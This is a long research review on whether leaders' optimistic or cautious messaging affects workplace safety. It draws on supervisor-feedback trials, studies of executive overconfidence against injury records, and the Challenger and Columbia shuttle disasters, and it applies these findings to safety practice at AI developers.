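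In *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, Zohar and Luria (2003) extended the method to an oil refinery, a pasta factory and a dairy plant, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in total. They measured existing behaviour for two months, gave feedback for three and then observed the plants for another four. In the oil refinery's refining section, the share of supervisors' exchanges that concerned safety rose from about 35 to 70 percent, while unsafe behaviour fell from about 20 percent to almost none. At the pasta factory, the share of exchanges about safety rose from 54 to 68 percent and unsafe behaviour fell from 16 percent to almost none. At the dairy plant, that share rose from 15 to nearly 50 percent, but unsafe behaviour levelled off at nearly 30 percent.

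Zohar and Luria describe no control group for these three plants, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. For example, a multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently taken over the pasta factory. Managers also told supervisors how they ranked against their colleagues, expressed approval or disapproval, and set targets for the next two weeks. A chief executive's speech about safety could have a much smaller effect without this kind of accountability.

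Feedback at the dairy plant had the least effect on workers' habit of jamming doors open. Zohar and Luria think this is because closing a door took extra effort, since drivers had to stop a cart or forklift twice on every trip. Those stops took only a few seconds, whereas caution at an AI company may delay a product by weeks and lose the company its lead, so encouragement from a supervisor may work even less well there.

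Pete Kines and colleagues tried the method on Danish building sites. *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), summarises the trial. Four foremen received eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, and three other foremen and their workers served as controls. The researchers followed up 8 and 16 weeks later. Before the coaching, safety came up in 6 to 16 percent of exchanges. It then came up about seven times as often in one of the two coached groups, but the other coached group showed no significant increase.

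The researchers also made more than 22,000 observations of whether workers and site conditions met safety requirements. The share meeting them rose by 7 percent in one coached group and 12 percent in the other, with no significant trend among the controls. Both coached groups became safer but only one clearly talked more about safety, so the coaching may have worked partly by other means, such as making foremen inspect their sites more closely. With only seven foremen, ordinary differences between sites could also have affected the result. EU-OSHA reports no fall in the foremen's communication about production and quality, so they did not have to neglect those subjects to talk about safety.

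*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) provides the strongest evidence, because Zohar and Polachek chose at random which supervisors would receive feedback. They studied 26 teams at a heavy manufacturing company, and the supervisors of 13 received feedback. When one of the chosen supervisors declined because he was about to retire, they moved his team to the control group and randomly picked a replacement.

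Researchers phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their latest conversation. Supervisors in the feedback group saw their results in two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, held six weeks apart, and set their own goals. On a three-point scale, the average importance of safety in these supervisors' messages rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and the average importance of speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. In the control group, safety rose only from 1.68 to 1.89 and speed hardly changed.

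The next table compares the two groups before and after the 12-week programme. The last column shows the feedback group's change minus the control group's change.

| Measure | Feedback group | Control group | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
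| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

The audit scores are more convincing than the questionnaires because they came from two outside consultants who did not know the purpose of the study or which teams belonged to which group, whereas workers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. But the researchers had excluded any hazards that depended on senior management from the audit. The scores therefore show how well teams managed the risks they controlled, and could not have reflected a change in the company's safety budget.

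The trial also cannot separate the effect of more talk about safety from the effect of less pressure to work fast, because both changed together. Some of the data needs correcting, since Zohar and Polachek report average ratings for teamwork messages as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1.

Nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Workers filled in the final questionnaire six to eight weeks after the programme ended, and the researchers had to cancel a follow-up planned for a year later because the company changed owners. A frontier developer may take longer than eight weeks to train a model and prepare it for release, and much longer to build a safety team.

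### Applying the results to AI developers

Safety messages may work because they are about safety, whatever their tone. In all these trials, researchers encouraged supervisors to raise the subject more often or give it more weight, and did not ask them to sound more worried. Zohar and Luria's categories for the exchanges that workers reported included praise and appreciation as well as warnings and corrections, so a supervisor could have improved his score by cheerfully thanking workers for wearing their goggles. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who says "we can make this safe, and here is what I need from each team" might do more for safety than one who talks gravely about extinction and then asks only about the launch date.

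The trials also suggest that everyday conversations matter more than speeches. Zohar and Polachek point out that most companies officially put safety first, and that employees learn the real priorities from what happens when safety and production conflict. They argue that a new message must come up in routine exchanges, not only on formal occasions. If the same is true of AI developers, a research manager's weekly questions about deadlines could affect safety more than the chief executive's speech at an all-hands meeting.

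A shop-floor supervisor can tell a worker to put up a railing today but, unlike a chief executive, usually cannot hire another inspector or postpone a building's opening. Zohar and Polachek expect that changing how senior managers talk would influence the levels below them, but they did not test this. Schwatka and colleagues (2019) describe a controlled trial by Mullen and Kelloway that gave leaders in Canadian healthcare a one-day course on leadership and safety. Compared with a control group, those leaders developed stronger intentions to promote safety, and their employees reported better safety leadership. Neither result shows whether the leaders spent more on safety.

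None of these experiments randomly varied a chief executive's message, and none asked people to set a company's safety budget after a hopeful or cautious briefing. A direct test could give managers identical facts about a product and ask them to divide a fixed budget between safety testing and an earlier launch. Some would read a hopeful letter from the chief executive and others a sober one. In each group, half the letters would discuss safety and half the product's prospects, which would help separate the effect of tone from that of subject. The researchers could also pay participants according to the product's simulated profits and accidents, so that they would earn less if they either neglected safety or overspent on it.

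Such a test would need about 800 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if hopeful letters reduce the average safety share by two percentage points and individual choices have a standard deviation of ten points. Detecting whether the effect of tone is two points larger in letters about safety than in letters about the product would take about 3,200. Frontier developers have far too few executives for that, so most participants would have to come from other industries.

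## Studies of executives, injury rates and workforce surveys

Researchers can control what people hear in an experiment, but they cannot use one to follow a chief executive through ten years of running a company. Economists and management researchers have instead matched information about executives with records of injuries and accidents at their companies. Most of these studies examine what executives are like or seem to believe, and few examine what they say.

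### Measuring overconfidence with share options

In these studies, overconfidence means a lasting tendency to overrate the prospects of one's own firm. Researchers can rarely question chief executives about it, so they look at what executives do with their share options. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If a chief executive can buy at $60 and the shares now trade at $100, using the option and selling the share would bring a profit of $40. That is 67 percent of the purchase price, so the option is 67 percent "in the money". The executive's salary and career already depend on the company, so a cautious person would take the profit and invest it elsewhere. Someone who keeps the option presumably expects the shares to rise further.

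Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate introduced this approach in 2005, and many researchers have adopted it. In a common version, researchers label executives overconfident if they hold options at least 67 percent in the money on at least two occasions. The label applies from the first occasion, even if they later sell. *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) divides the profit by the current share price instead of the purchase price. With that formula, the executive in the example scores 40 percent, and would score 67 percent only if the share price reached about $182.

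Nobody can hold such valuable options unless the share price has risen a great deal, so the "overconfident" label partly identifies successful companies. This pattern appears in Banerjee and colleagues' own figures for the ratio of each company's stock-market value to the book value of its assets. The ratio averaged 1.36, and a year later it was about 0.54 higher at companies with overconfident chief executives than at similar companies. A successful company can more easily afford good equipment, whatever its leader's temperament.

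*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists other reasons why executives may keep their options. They may be comfortable with risk and want to put off paying tax, have protected themselves against a fall in the share price by other means, or have good grounds for thinking the shares are cheap. The board may also forbid them to sell.

To check what the measure captures, Kaplan and colleagues used four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had conducted with candidates for senior jobs, 67 of whom later ran public companies. Nine of the 67 counted as overconfident under an older version of the measure, which identifies executives who hold options at least 40 percent in the money until the options' final year. The interviewers had given these nine lower scores on traits including analytical skill, organisation, listening and openness to criticism. Psychologists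 have found similar weaknesses in overconfident people, so Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects overconfidence. But nine people is a very small sample, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself. If poor listening is part of the trait, employees may also find it harder to get a warning through to an overconfident leader.

### From share options to accident records

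To connect the label with safety, researchers estimate an equation for every company in every year. The main one in Banerjee and colleagues has this form:

ln(1 + accidents) = a + b × overconfident + controls + error

"Overconfident" is 1 if the chief executive has the label and 0 otherwise, so b is the difference that remains between the two groups of companies after accounting for the controls. These include the chief executive's age, tenure, bonus and shareholding, and the company's size, debt, share returns, research spending and capital spending. The equation also compares each company only with others in the same industry and year.

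Controls remove only measured differences. If companies with modern factories tend to hire confident executives, and the equation doesn't include factory age, b will be negative even if the executives have done nothing for safety.

### Two studies with opposite results

*Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. The paper traced the difference to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions and where staff turnover was high, and weaker at companies with a stronger union presence or more effective corporate governance. The injury data came from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which collected figures for individual factories, warehouses and other sites.

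Banerjee and colleagues found the opposite. Using accident data released under right-to-know law for 20,705 company-years between 1994 and 2015, they report about 2.4 percent fewer accidents under overconfident chief executives. The reduction was 4.4 percent in accident-prone industries such as mining, construction and manufacturing, and they found no clear difference in other industries. When an overconfident chief executive replaced one who was not, accidents fell by about 6 percent. The researchers argue that overconfident executives overestimate the returns on investment and so spend heavily on new equipment and research, which makes workplaces safer as a side effect.

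The size of this effect is very uncertain. The equation uses the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents, and at least three quarters of the company-years had no accidents. For a typical company, a 2.4 percent fall in "one plus accidents" means about 0.024 fewer accidents a year, roughly 8 percent of the average of 0.29. When Banerjee and colleagues use a model designed for counts of rare events, their estimate implies about 55 percent fewer accidents. For companies short of cash, they report a reduction of 14 percentage points in their introduction but 2.9 percent in their detailed results.

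A bigger problem with their explanation is that companies that spent more on buildings and equipment, relative to sales, had more accidents. Companies that spent more on research had fewer, but Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because they own less of the machinery that causes accidents. The main equation also controls for both kinds of spending, so the 2.4 percent is a difference between companies that invest similar shares of their sales. Investment in the same year cannot explain that difference, although investment in earlier years might. Banerjee and colleagues also tested separately whether investment accounts for part of the total effect and got positive results, but such tests can mislead when an unmeasured factor, such as commercial success, influences both investment and accidents.

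The studies might disagree partly because they cover different years. The OSHA programme ended in 2011, while the other accident data continue to 2015. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also tightened oversight of executives in the United States, which led overconfident executives to invest less. After 2002, the favourable effect in Banerjee and colleagues' data disappeared outside accident-prone industries and even reversed slightly. But in accident-prone industries, companies with overconfident executives still had about 3.8 percent fewer accidents, so the difference in years probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

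A better explanation may be that the two studies count different events. OSHA's figures cover injuries and illnesses of individual workers, which are common. The accidents in Banerjee and colleagues' data are rare, and many will be leaks, fires and explosions if they were reported under the federal right-to-know law of 1986, which concerns hazardous chemicals. Both studies could be right if, for example, a new chemical plant leaked less often but its operators worked longer shifts and hurt their backs more often. An optimistic AI developer might likewise buy better security for its models while exhausting the people who test them.

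Reporting may also matter, because much of the information in both sets of records comes from the companies themselves. If overconfident leaders discourage bad news, their companies will look safer in the records than they are. That could help explain why Banerjee and colleagues found fewer accidents, and it would mean that Chen and colleagues underestimated the harm. The commercial success of companies with overconfident leaders could likewise explain fewer accidents, but not more injuries.

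Other studies of overconfident executives are also divided. *Do overconfident CEOs stay out of trouble?* found that overconfident chief executives faced fewer complaints of unfair labour practices from 2000 to 2014. *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (World Economic Forum, 2016) reports that they invested less in social responsibility, a category that includes employee benefits and support for women on the board. It also mentions evidence that overconfident executives buy less insurance, which is what one would expect from leaders who underestimate the chance of a loss, as in the model of a company deciding alone.

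On balance, overconfident executives probably make ordinary injuries more common, while their effect on rare, serious accidents remains unclear. Frontier developers tend to make major decisions centrally and have little union presence, which are among the conditions in which Chen and colleagues found the most harm. The favourable result is harder to apply. Banerjee and colleagues found it mainly at companies short of cash, where other leaders would have cut investment. They counted a company as short of cash unless its free cash flow, relative to its assets, was in the top quarter. A developer that spends more than it earns would therefore fall into this group even if investors were eager to give it more money.

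### Growth-focused leaders and survivors of disasters

Traits other than overconfidence might also affect safety. In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) compared chief executives who focus on achieving gains with those who focus on preventing losses, using injury data from 2002 to 2011 for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Companies whose leaders focused on preventing losses had fewer injuries. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to the aggressive workloads that gain-focused leaders impose.

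Earlier research found that growth-focused executives start more social initiatives than prevention-focused ones. Qian and colleagues point out that many social duties are duties not to harm people, and that growth-focused leaders seem to do worse at these. Similarly, an AI executive could sincerely pay for medical research and still give the testing team too little time.

A growth focus did more harm when a company had plenty of opportunities to grow, as AI companies have had in recent years. A prevention focus protected employees less after stock analysts had downgraded the company, apparently because cautious leaders then worried more about failing their shareholders. A growth focus differs from optimism, because people can pursue a large gain while knowing that they will probably fail.

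In *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces*, Magnan, Qiu and Wang describe their 2026 study of whether executives' caution can be traced to childhood. They identified where more than 500 chief executives of large US companies had lived between the ages of 5 and 15, and matched those places with county records of floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. They classed executives in the top tenth for economic damage as having had an early traumatic experience. From 2002 to 2011, those executives' companies had almost 24 percent fewer injuries per hour worked than comparable companies. According to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, the researchers controlled for company size, industry, financial pressure and union strength, as well as the chief executive's power, gender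 and age.

This design has an advantage over the studies of share options, because injuries at a company cannot have caused a flood during its leader's childhood. But boards choose chief executives, and a company that already cares about safety might prefer a certain kind of person. The result may also depend on only about 50 people, if about a tenth of the executives were in the disaster group.

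The comparison group creates another difficulty. *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk‐Loving*, an earlier study, measured exposure by the share of a county's population that had died in disasters. It found that executives with moderate exposure took the most risk, judged by their companies' borrowing, acquisitions and share price swings. Executives with very little or very severe exposure took less. Magnan and colleagues' comparison group probably includes many people with moderate exposure, so part of the 24 percent gap may come from unusually bold leaders in that group rather than unusually careful survivors. Magnan and colleagues think empathy is a more likely explanation than caution, because further tests did not support a general dislike of risk as the cause.

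The effect was strongest where chief executives had more power over their boards, where companies faced intense pressure to meet earnings targets, and where unions were weak. Magnan argues that a powerful chief executive who believes in safety can pursue it despite objections about its cost. If so, the beliefs of an AI company's leader should matter most where that leader has unusual control. Fredrik Huhtamäki's doctoral thesis at Hanken, a Finnish business school, also found better workplace safety under powerful chief executives.

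Researchers have studied many other executive traits. Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025), in *Leading safely*, found injury rates 12.7 percent lower under chief executives with experience in a broad range of jobs and industries. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, in *Do Women Executives Make Workplaces Safer?*, found fewer safety violations at companies with more female executives.

Many of these studies rely on the same records. OSHA ran its data programme from 1996 to 2011, then lost the funding. It changed its reporting rules in 2002, so most researchers use only data from 2002 to 2011. If they tested 20 irrelevant traits, about one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, and journals would be more likely to publish that result than the other 19. Several positive findings from the same records are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from separate sources.

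Researchers suggest that employees' workload partly explains why overconfidence, a focus on growth, narrow experience and a lack of women executives are each linked to differences in safety. The hours and deadlines of testing staff are therefore promising things to measure at AI developers, perhaps more so than their leaders' personalities.

### Earnings targets and legal liability

Pressure from investors can make workplaces more dangerous, whatever the chief executive is like. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) examined OSHA injury data for 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, covering 35,350 site-years according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. They compared each company's profits with stock analysts' forecasts. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reports that injury rates were about 12 percent higher at companies that met or barely beat the forecasts. New Equipment Digest reports that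 rates were lower at companies that comfortably beat the forecasts or clearly missed them.

This pattern fits the idea that managers will cut corners when they can just reach a target by doing so, since those far above it have no need to and those far below it have little to gain. In companies that narrowly reached the forecasts, Caskey and Ozel linked injuries to higher output per employee and to discretionary spending, the costs managers can most easily change. They interpret this as companies cutting training and oversight.

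Caskey and Ozel's finding suggests another way optimistic talk could affect safety. Executives help shape analysts' forecasts by publishing their own. A chief executive who promises investors too much may later have to choose between disappointing them and cutting costs, and staff could lose training or testing time even if they never heard or believed the promise. Caskey and Ozel did not test this whole sequence. To test it, researchers would have to check whether companies that issue over-optimistic forecasts have more injuries as the deadline approaches. At an AI developer, the promise might be a release date, and researchers would look for cuts in the final weeks of testing.

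Legal liability can have the opposite effect. In *Gantler v. Stephens*, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in January 2009 that senior executives owe shareholders the same duties of loyalty and care as board members do. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) used the ruling as a natural experiment. It compared changes in injury rates from 2006 to 2011 at sites owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with changes at similar sites in the same industries owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Subtracting the second change from the first removed the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general improvement in equipment.

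Injury rates at the Delaware companies' sites fell by about 8 to 11 percent relative to the others in the two years after the ruling. The two groups had followed similar trends in the three years before. The ruling came during a financial crisis, but Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how profitability, share returns or employment growth changed around that time. The drop was larger where no executive responsible for managing risk sat on the board, which makes sense because board members already had these duties. It was also larger at companies with an established risk-management system and smaller at those short of money.

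This is stronger evidence of cause than the studies of personality, because the court's decision had nothing to do with the character of any particular company's leader. It also reveals another confounder, legal liability. Shen and colleagues cite research by Levy, Shalev and Zur (2017), who found that the same ruling made finance chiefs more cautious in their speeches at investor conferences and quicker to disclose bad news. Greater liability could therefore have caused both the more sober talk and the fall in injuries at Delaware companies. Someone who compared speeches with injury records without knowing about the ruling might conclude that sober talk prevents injuries. The same pattern could appear among AI developers if a new law made executives liable for both misleading statements and unsafe products.

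Most chief executives already sat on their company's board, so the ruling mainly affected other executives, such as the heads of finance, legal affairs and risk. A study of AI developers that scored only the chief executive's statements could miss changes these other executives made.

### Injuries and spending

A company may have a low injury rate because it spends a lot on safety, because its work is easy, or because it has been lucky. The table shows what each main study examined besides injuries or accidents.

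| Study | Main result | Other evidence examined |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Fewer accidents under overconfident leaders | Research and capital spending |
| Chen and colleagues | More injuries under overconfident leaders | Workload and safety culture |
| Qian and colleagues | Fewer injuries under prevention-focused leaders | Workload |
| Magnan and colleagues | Almost 24% fewer injuries under leaders exposed to severe disasters | Investment in health and safety programmes, and workload |
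| Caskey and Ozel | About 12% more injuries when profits just reach forecasts | Discretionary spending and output per employee |
| Shen and colleagues | 8–11% fewer injuries after liability rose | Risk-management systems and financial constraints |

Magnan and colleagues come closest to observing safety investment. They found that companies led by executives exposed to severe disasters were more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to ease excessive workloads, but they do not report how much these companies invested. Discretionary spending is a poor proxy for safety investment because it mixes safety training with costs unrelated to safety. Capital spending is worse, since a company can build a larger factory without making it safer. Counting an AI developer's new data centre as safety investment would be the same mistake.

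### How a chief executive's priorities reach front-line staff

To study how decisions at the top change work further down, which company records cannot show, Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016) surveyed 2,714 front-line employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organisations, including hospitals, factories and building firms. According to Tucker and Germain's summary in *New Research* (2017), chief executives mainly influence the senior managers around them, who pass the priority on safety down to supervisors. Supervisors' support for safety is in turn associated with fewer injuries among front-line staff.

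An effect can become very small as it passes through such a chain. Suppose the chain has three links, each with a correlation of 0.4. If nothing else connects the chief executive's priorities to front-line injuries, the correlation between them has a magnitude of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. A study that compared only those two things would need about 1,900 organisations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Finding no link between an AI executive's speeches and the behaviour of testing staff would therefore be weak evidence that the speeches have no influence. The chain may be shorter at an AI developer, where a chief executive might attend the meeting on whether to approve a release.

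Tucker and Germain warn against what researchers call the "romance of leadership", the belief that a leader's charisma directly determines how an organisation performs. They list ten questions from the study that chief executives can use to judge themselves. Several concern resources and authority, including whether they provide all the equipment needed for safe work, consider safety when setting schedules, and give safety staff enough power to do their jobs. Only a few concern communication, such as providing information and supporting safety events. A chief executive could therefore score well while making few speeches about safety, or score badly despite being an inspiring speaker if they refused to pay for equipment.

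Employees answering a safety climate survey may be judging budgets and deadlines as well as their leaders' words. If a survey at an AI company showed that staff doubted their leaders' commitment to safety, the reason might be the leaders' optimistic tone, but it might also be a cancelled experiment or a rushed launch.

Surveys also suffer from shared-source bias, which arises when the same people supply both halves of a comparison. For example, researchers might ask workers how much their manager cares about safety and how often they have been hurt. A worker who is angry about pay may give the manager a low mark and also remember more injuries. If mood accounted for a quarter of the variation in answers to each question and nothing else connected them, the answers would have a correlation of −0.25, even though the manager's attitude had no effect on injuries.

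That is about as strong as the link of −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found in 2010 between a group's safety climate and its later injuries. Studies avoid much of this bias when they compare surveys with official injury records or put the two questions to different people. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr reduced it by questioning three levels of staff, so they could compare senior managers' answers with supervisors' answers. Zohar and Polachek went further in their trial with supervisors by using outside inspectors.

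Even an unbiased correlation of −0.24 would be modest. Differences in climate would account for about 6 percent of the variation in injuries between groups (the square of −0.24 is about 0.06). Injuries can also change employees' views, so influence can run up the chain of command. After a serious injury, front-line staff may lose faith in their supervisors, and senior managers may start asking the chief executive for money. A single survey taken afterwards would show matching views of safety at every level, which researchers could wrongly attribute to the chief executive's influence.

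An AI developer that wanted to learn from such a survey would need to compare staff opinions about safety with something like an injury record, a separate measure that did not depend on anyone's mood. It could use the number of faults users report after a release, or the share of planned tests completed beforehand.

### Traits, perceptions and speeches

The studies of share options are meant to measure a trait of executives, and the surveys measure what employees perceive. An executive's speech can fail to match either one, and employees may ignore it because they remember last year's budget.

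In *Are Employees Safer When the CEO Looks Greedy?*, O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues found that workplaces were safer under chief executives whom others perceived as greedy. They argue that these executives have more reason to prevent accidents because they know observers will take their reputation into account if something goes wrong. An AI executive with a reputation for reckless optimism might have a similar reason to spend more on safety, although nobody seems to have tested this.

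A few researchers have used language or public statements instead of share options. Banerjee and colleagues repeated their analysis with newspaper and magazine articles from 2000 to 2006. They counted articles that described a chief executive with words such as "confident" or "optimistic" and subtracted those that used words such as "cautious". Companies whose chief executives scored higher had fewer accidents. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking optimistic language with safety, and the result contradicts the critics of AI companies. But journalists chose the words, and they may call a chief executive confident simply because the company is doing well.

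Kaplan and colleagues used companies' profit forecasts as another measure and found that chief executives who issued over-optimistic forecasts also tended to be rated lower for general ability. A forecast is a public statement that researchers can later compare with the actual profit, which they cannot do with most hopeful remarks about AI. Kaplan and colleagues did not examine safety.

Transcripts of earnings calls record executives' own words as they present results to investors and answer questions. Researchers writing for the Cutter Consortium analysed such transcripts for more than 14,564 company-years between 2002 and 2023, but they studied how overconfidence affects a company's complexity. Their transcripts overlap with OSHA's comparable injury records from 2002 to 2011. Researchers could therefore score how hopeful each chief executive sounded and test whether injuries rose the following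 year, after allowing for profits, earnings pressure and legal liability. They could also score prepared remarks separately from answers to unexpected questions, since lawyers and press officers have less control over the answers.

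## Accident investigations in spaceflight, oil, aviation, nuclear power and deep-sea diving

Official reports on six disasters let readers compare what leaders said about safety with what they did to safety staff and funding, and check whether the investigators thought one had led to the other.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The morning was unusually cold, and a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the solid-fuel boosters.

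NASA began calling the shuttle "operational" in 1982, as though it were an airliner rather than an experimental craft. It also promised frequent flights. *Pressures on the System* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that one early plan called for a mission every week, and that in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA never provided enough resources for that schedule, and even the nine missions of 1985 strained the system. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), written by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board after NASA lost a second shuttle, adds that budget shortages had led the agency to cut safety staff before the Challenger accident.

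NASA's optimism did much of its damage because the agency had promised 24 shuttle flights a year. Employees who had never believed in that target still had to prepare to meet it, with too few spare parts and too little time for training. An over-optimistic profit forecast could put similar pressure on a company's staff.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

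A gap that large would matter for spending. A White House advisory committee later put the cost of recovering from Challenger at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. Even without counting the crew's lives, avoiding a loss of that size would justify spending up to $120 million per flight to remove the danger entirely by the engineers' estimate, but only $120,000 by the managers' estimate.

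The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. About 1 in 25 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

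The shuttle's first 24 flights were too few to show which estimate was right. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79 percent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' figure a probability of only about 56 percent after those flights.

In Feynman's comparison, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of a main-engine failure at 1 in 300 while the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000, so it does not show that optimistic leaders had persuaded anyone else. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, were more optimistic than those at Marshall and said 1 in 10,000. Feynman did not say whether managers exaggerated for the public or for themselves. The claim that the chance of success was "very close to 1.0" came from a safety analysis for launching plutonium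 power supplies, where NASA had an obvious reason to sound confident.

The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* emphasises that bad news did not reach the people who decided to launch. They did not know about the O-rings' recent problems, or that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, still opposed a launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit after their own managers had overruled them. The Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* notes that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch. Thiokol engineers later testified that their managers' authority had intimidated them and that they lacked the figures to object further. Optimistic leaders might discourage staff from raising problems in a similar way, but the managers' authority and the demand for figures could have silenced the engineers under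 pessimistic leaders too.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing a crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. NASA was building the International Space Station on a flat budget. From 1994, the White House budget office required NASA to cover any overspending on the station from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme.

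Dan Goldin, who led NASA from 1992 to 2001, denied that budget cuts endangered shuttle crews. In 1994 he told an audience that whenever he asked for cuts, people warned him about shuttle safety, and added, "I think that's a bunch of crap." In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less NASA oversight. The committee recommended freezing the design and shrinking the safety organisation "without reducing safety". The table lists such statements beside the board's figures for staff and shuttle upgrades.

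| Year | Shuttle workforce | Upgrade budget | Statement that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 27,538 | $454.5m | Goldin dismisses warnings about cuts |
| 1995 | 25,346 | $247.2m | Kraft's committee calls the shuttle mature |
| 1999 | 18,068 | $175.2m | Goldin warns of a "Space Launch Crisis" |
| 2001 | 18,012 | $289.3m | A senior official testifies that risk has fallen more than fivefold |

The largest fall in upgrades came in the 1995 financial year, which began five months before Kraft's committee reported. NASA had also cut the shuttle's operating costs by 21 percent between 1991 and 1994. By early 1995, it expected the programme to need $2.5 billion more over five years than the White House was likely to approve. The committee's optimism therefore cannot have started the cuts, though it may have helped them continue. NASA accepted the committee's advice and halted several planned upgrades,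 but reversed that decision a year later. Between 1995 and 1997, the workforce fell by another 23 percent.

Goldin's tone changed in June 1999, when he wrote to the White House that the upgrade budget was too small for significant safety improvements. By 2002 that budget had more than doubled, to $379.5 million. Critics of optimistic talk would predict such an increase after a change in tone, but two close calls on a flight in July 1999 could also explain it. But when the cost of operating the shuttle rose, NASA cut its five-year plan for upgrades by 34 percent. The official who testified optimistically about risk in 2001 may have had good reason, because the upgrade budget was growing at the time.

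The board listed the description of the shuttle as operational among the accident's organisational causes, along with limited resources and schedule pressure, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Richard Truly, who ran NASA before Goldin, had said that the word hadn't "fooled anybody within the program" but had been the wrong signal to send to the public. But the Challenger commission suggested that managers may have forgotten that the shuttle was still experimental, "partly because of their own well-nurtured image of the program". If so, leaders' public optimism had helped to change their own beliefs.

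After the Challenger accident, NASA stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, but it kept planning as though the shuttle could fly on any date it chose. The board observed that NASA's leaders stressed the importance of safety while cutting safety personnel, and that employees could take the cuts as a sign that efficiency mattered more. Zohar and Polachek similarly concluded that workers learn a company's real priorities from how it acts.

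The effect of optimism was clearest during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. Engineers asked three times for military equipment to be used to photograph the damaged wing. Managers already believed that foam was a maintenance problem, and they asked who had a "mandatory" need for the pictures. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied instead on a computer model, although the foam that hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

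Money does not explain this refusal well, because the equipment already existed. Schedule pressure may have contributed, since the chair of the mission's management team was also due to manage the next launch and did not want to delay it. NASA later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage within the first week. An unfounded belief can therefore lead managers to refuse a cheap precaution even when money is not the obstacle.

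### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In 1996 she named the habit behind it "normalisation of deviance", in which people repeatedly accept a departure from what a design is supposed to do until they no longer see it as a departure.

The O-rings were not designed to erode at all. When hot gas burned through a third of one O-ring's radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because an O-ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor left.

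He found the same pattern in the main engines. NASA originally required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the running time it wanted to approve. For one set of turbine blades, it ended up allowing 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had first found cracks. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, and so treated cracks as a maintenance issue instead of a flight safety issue.

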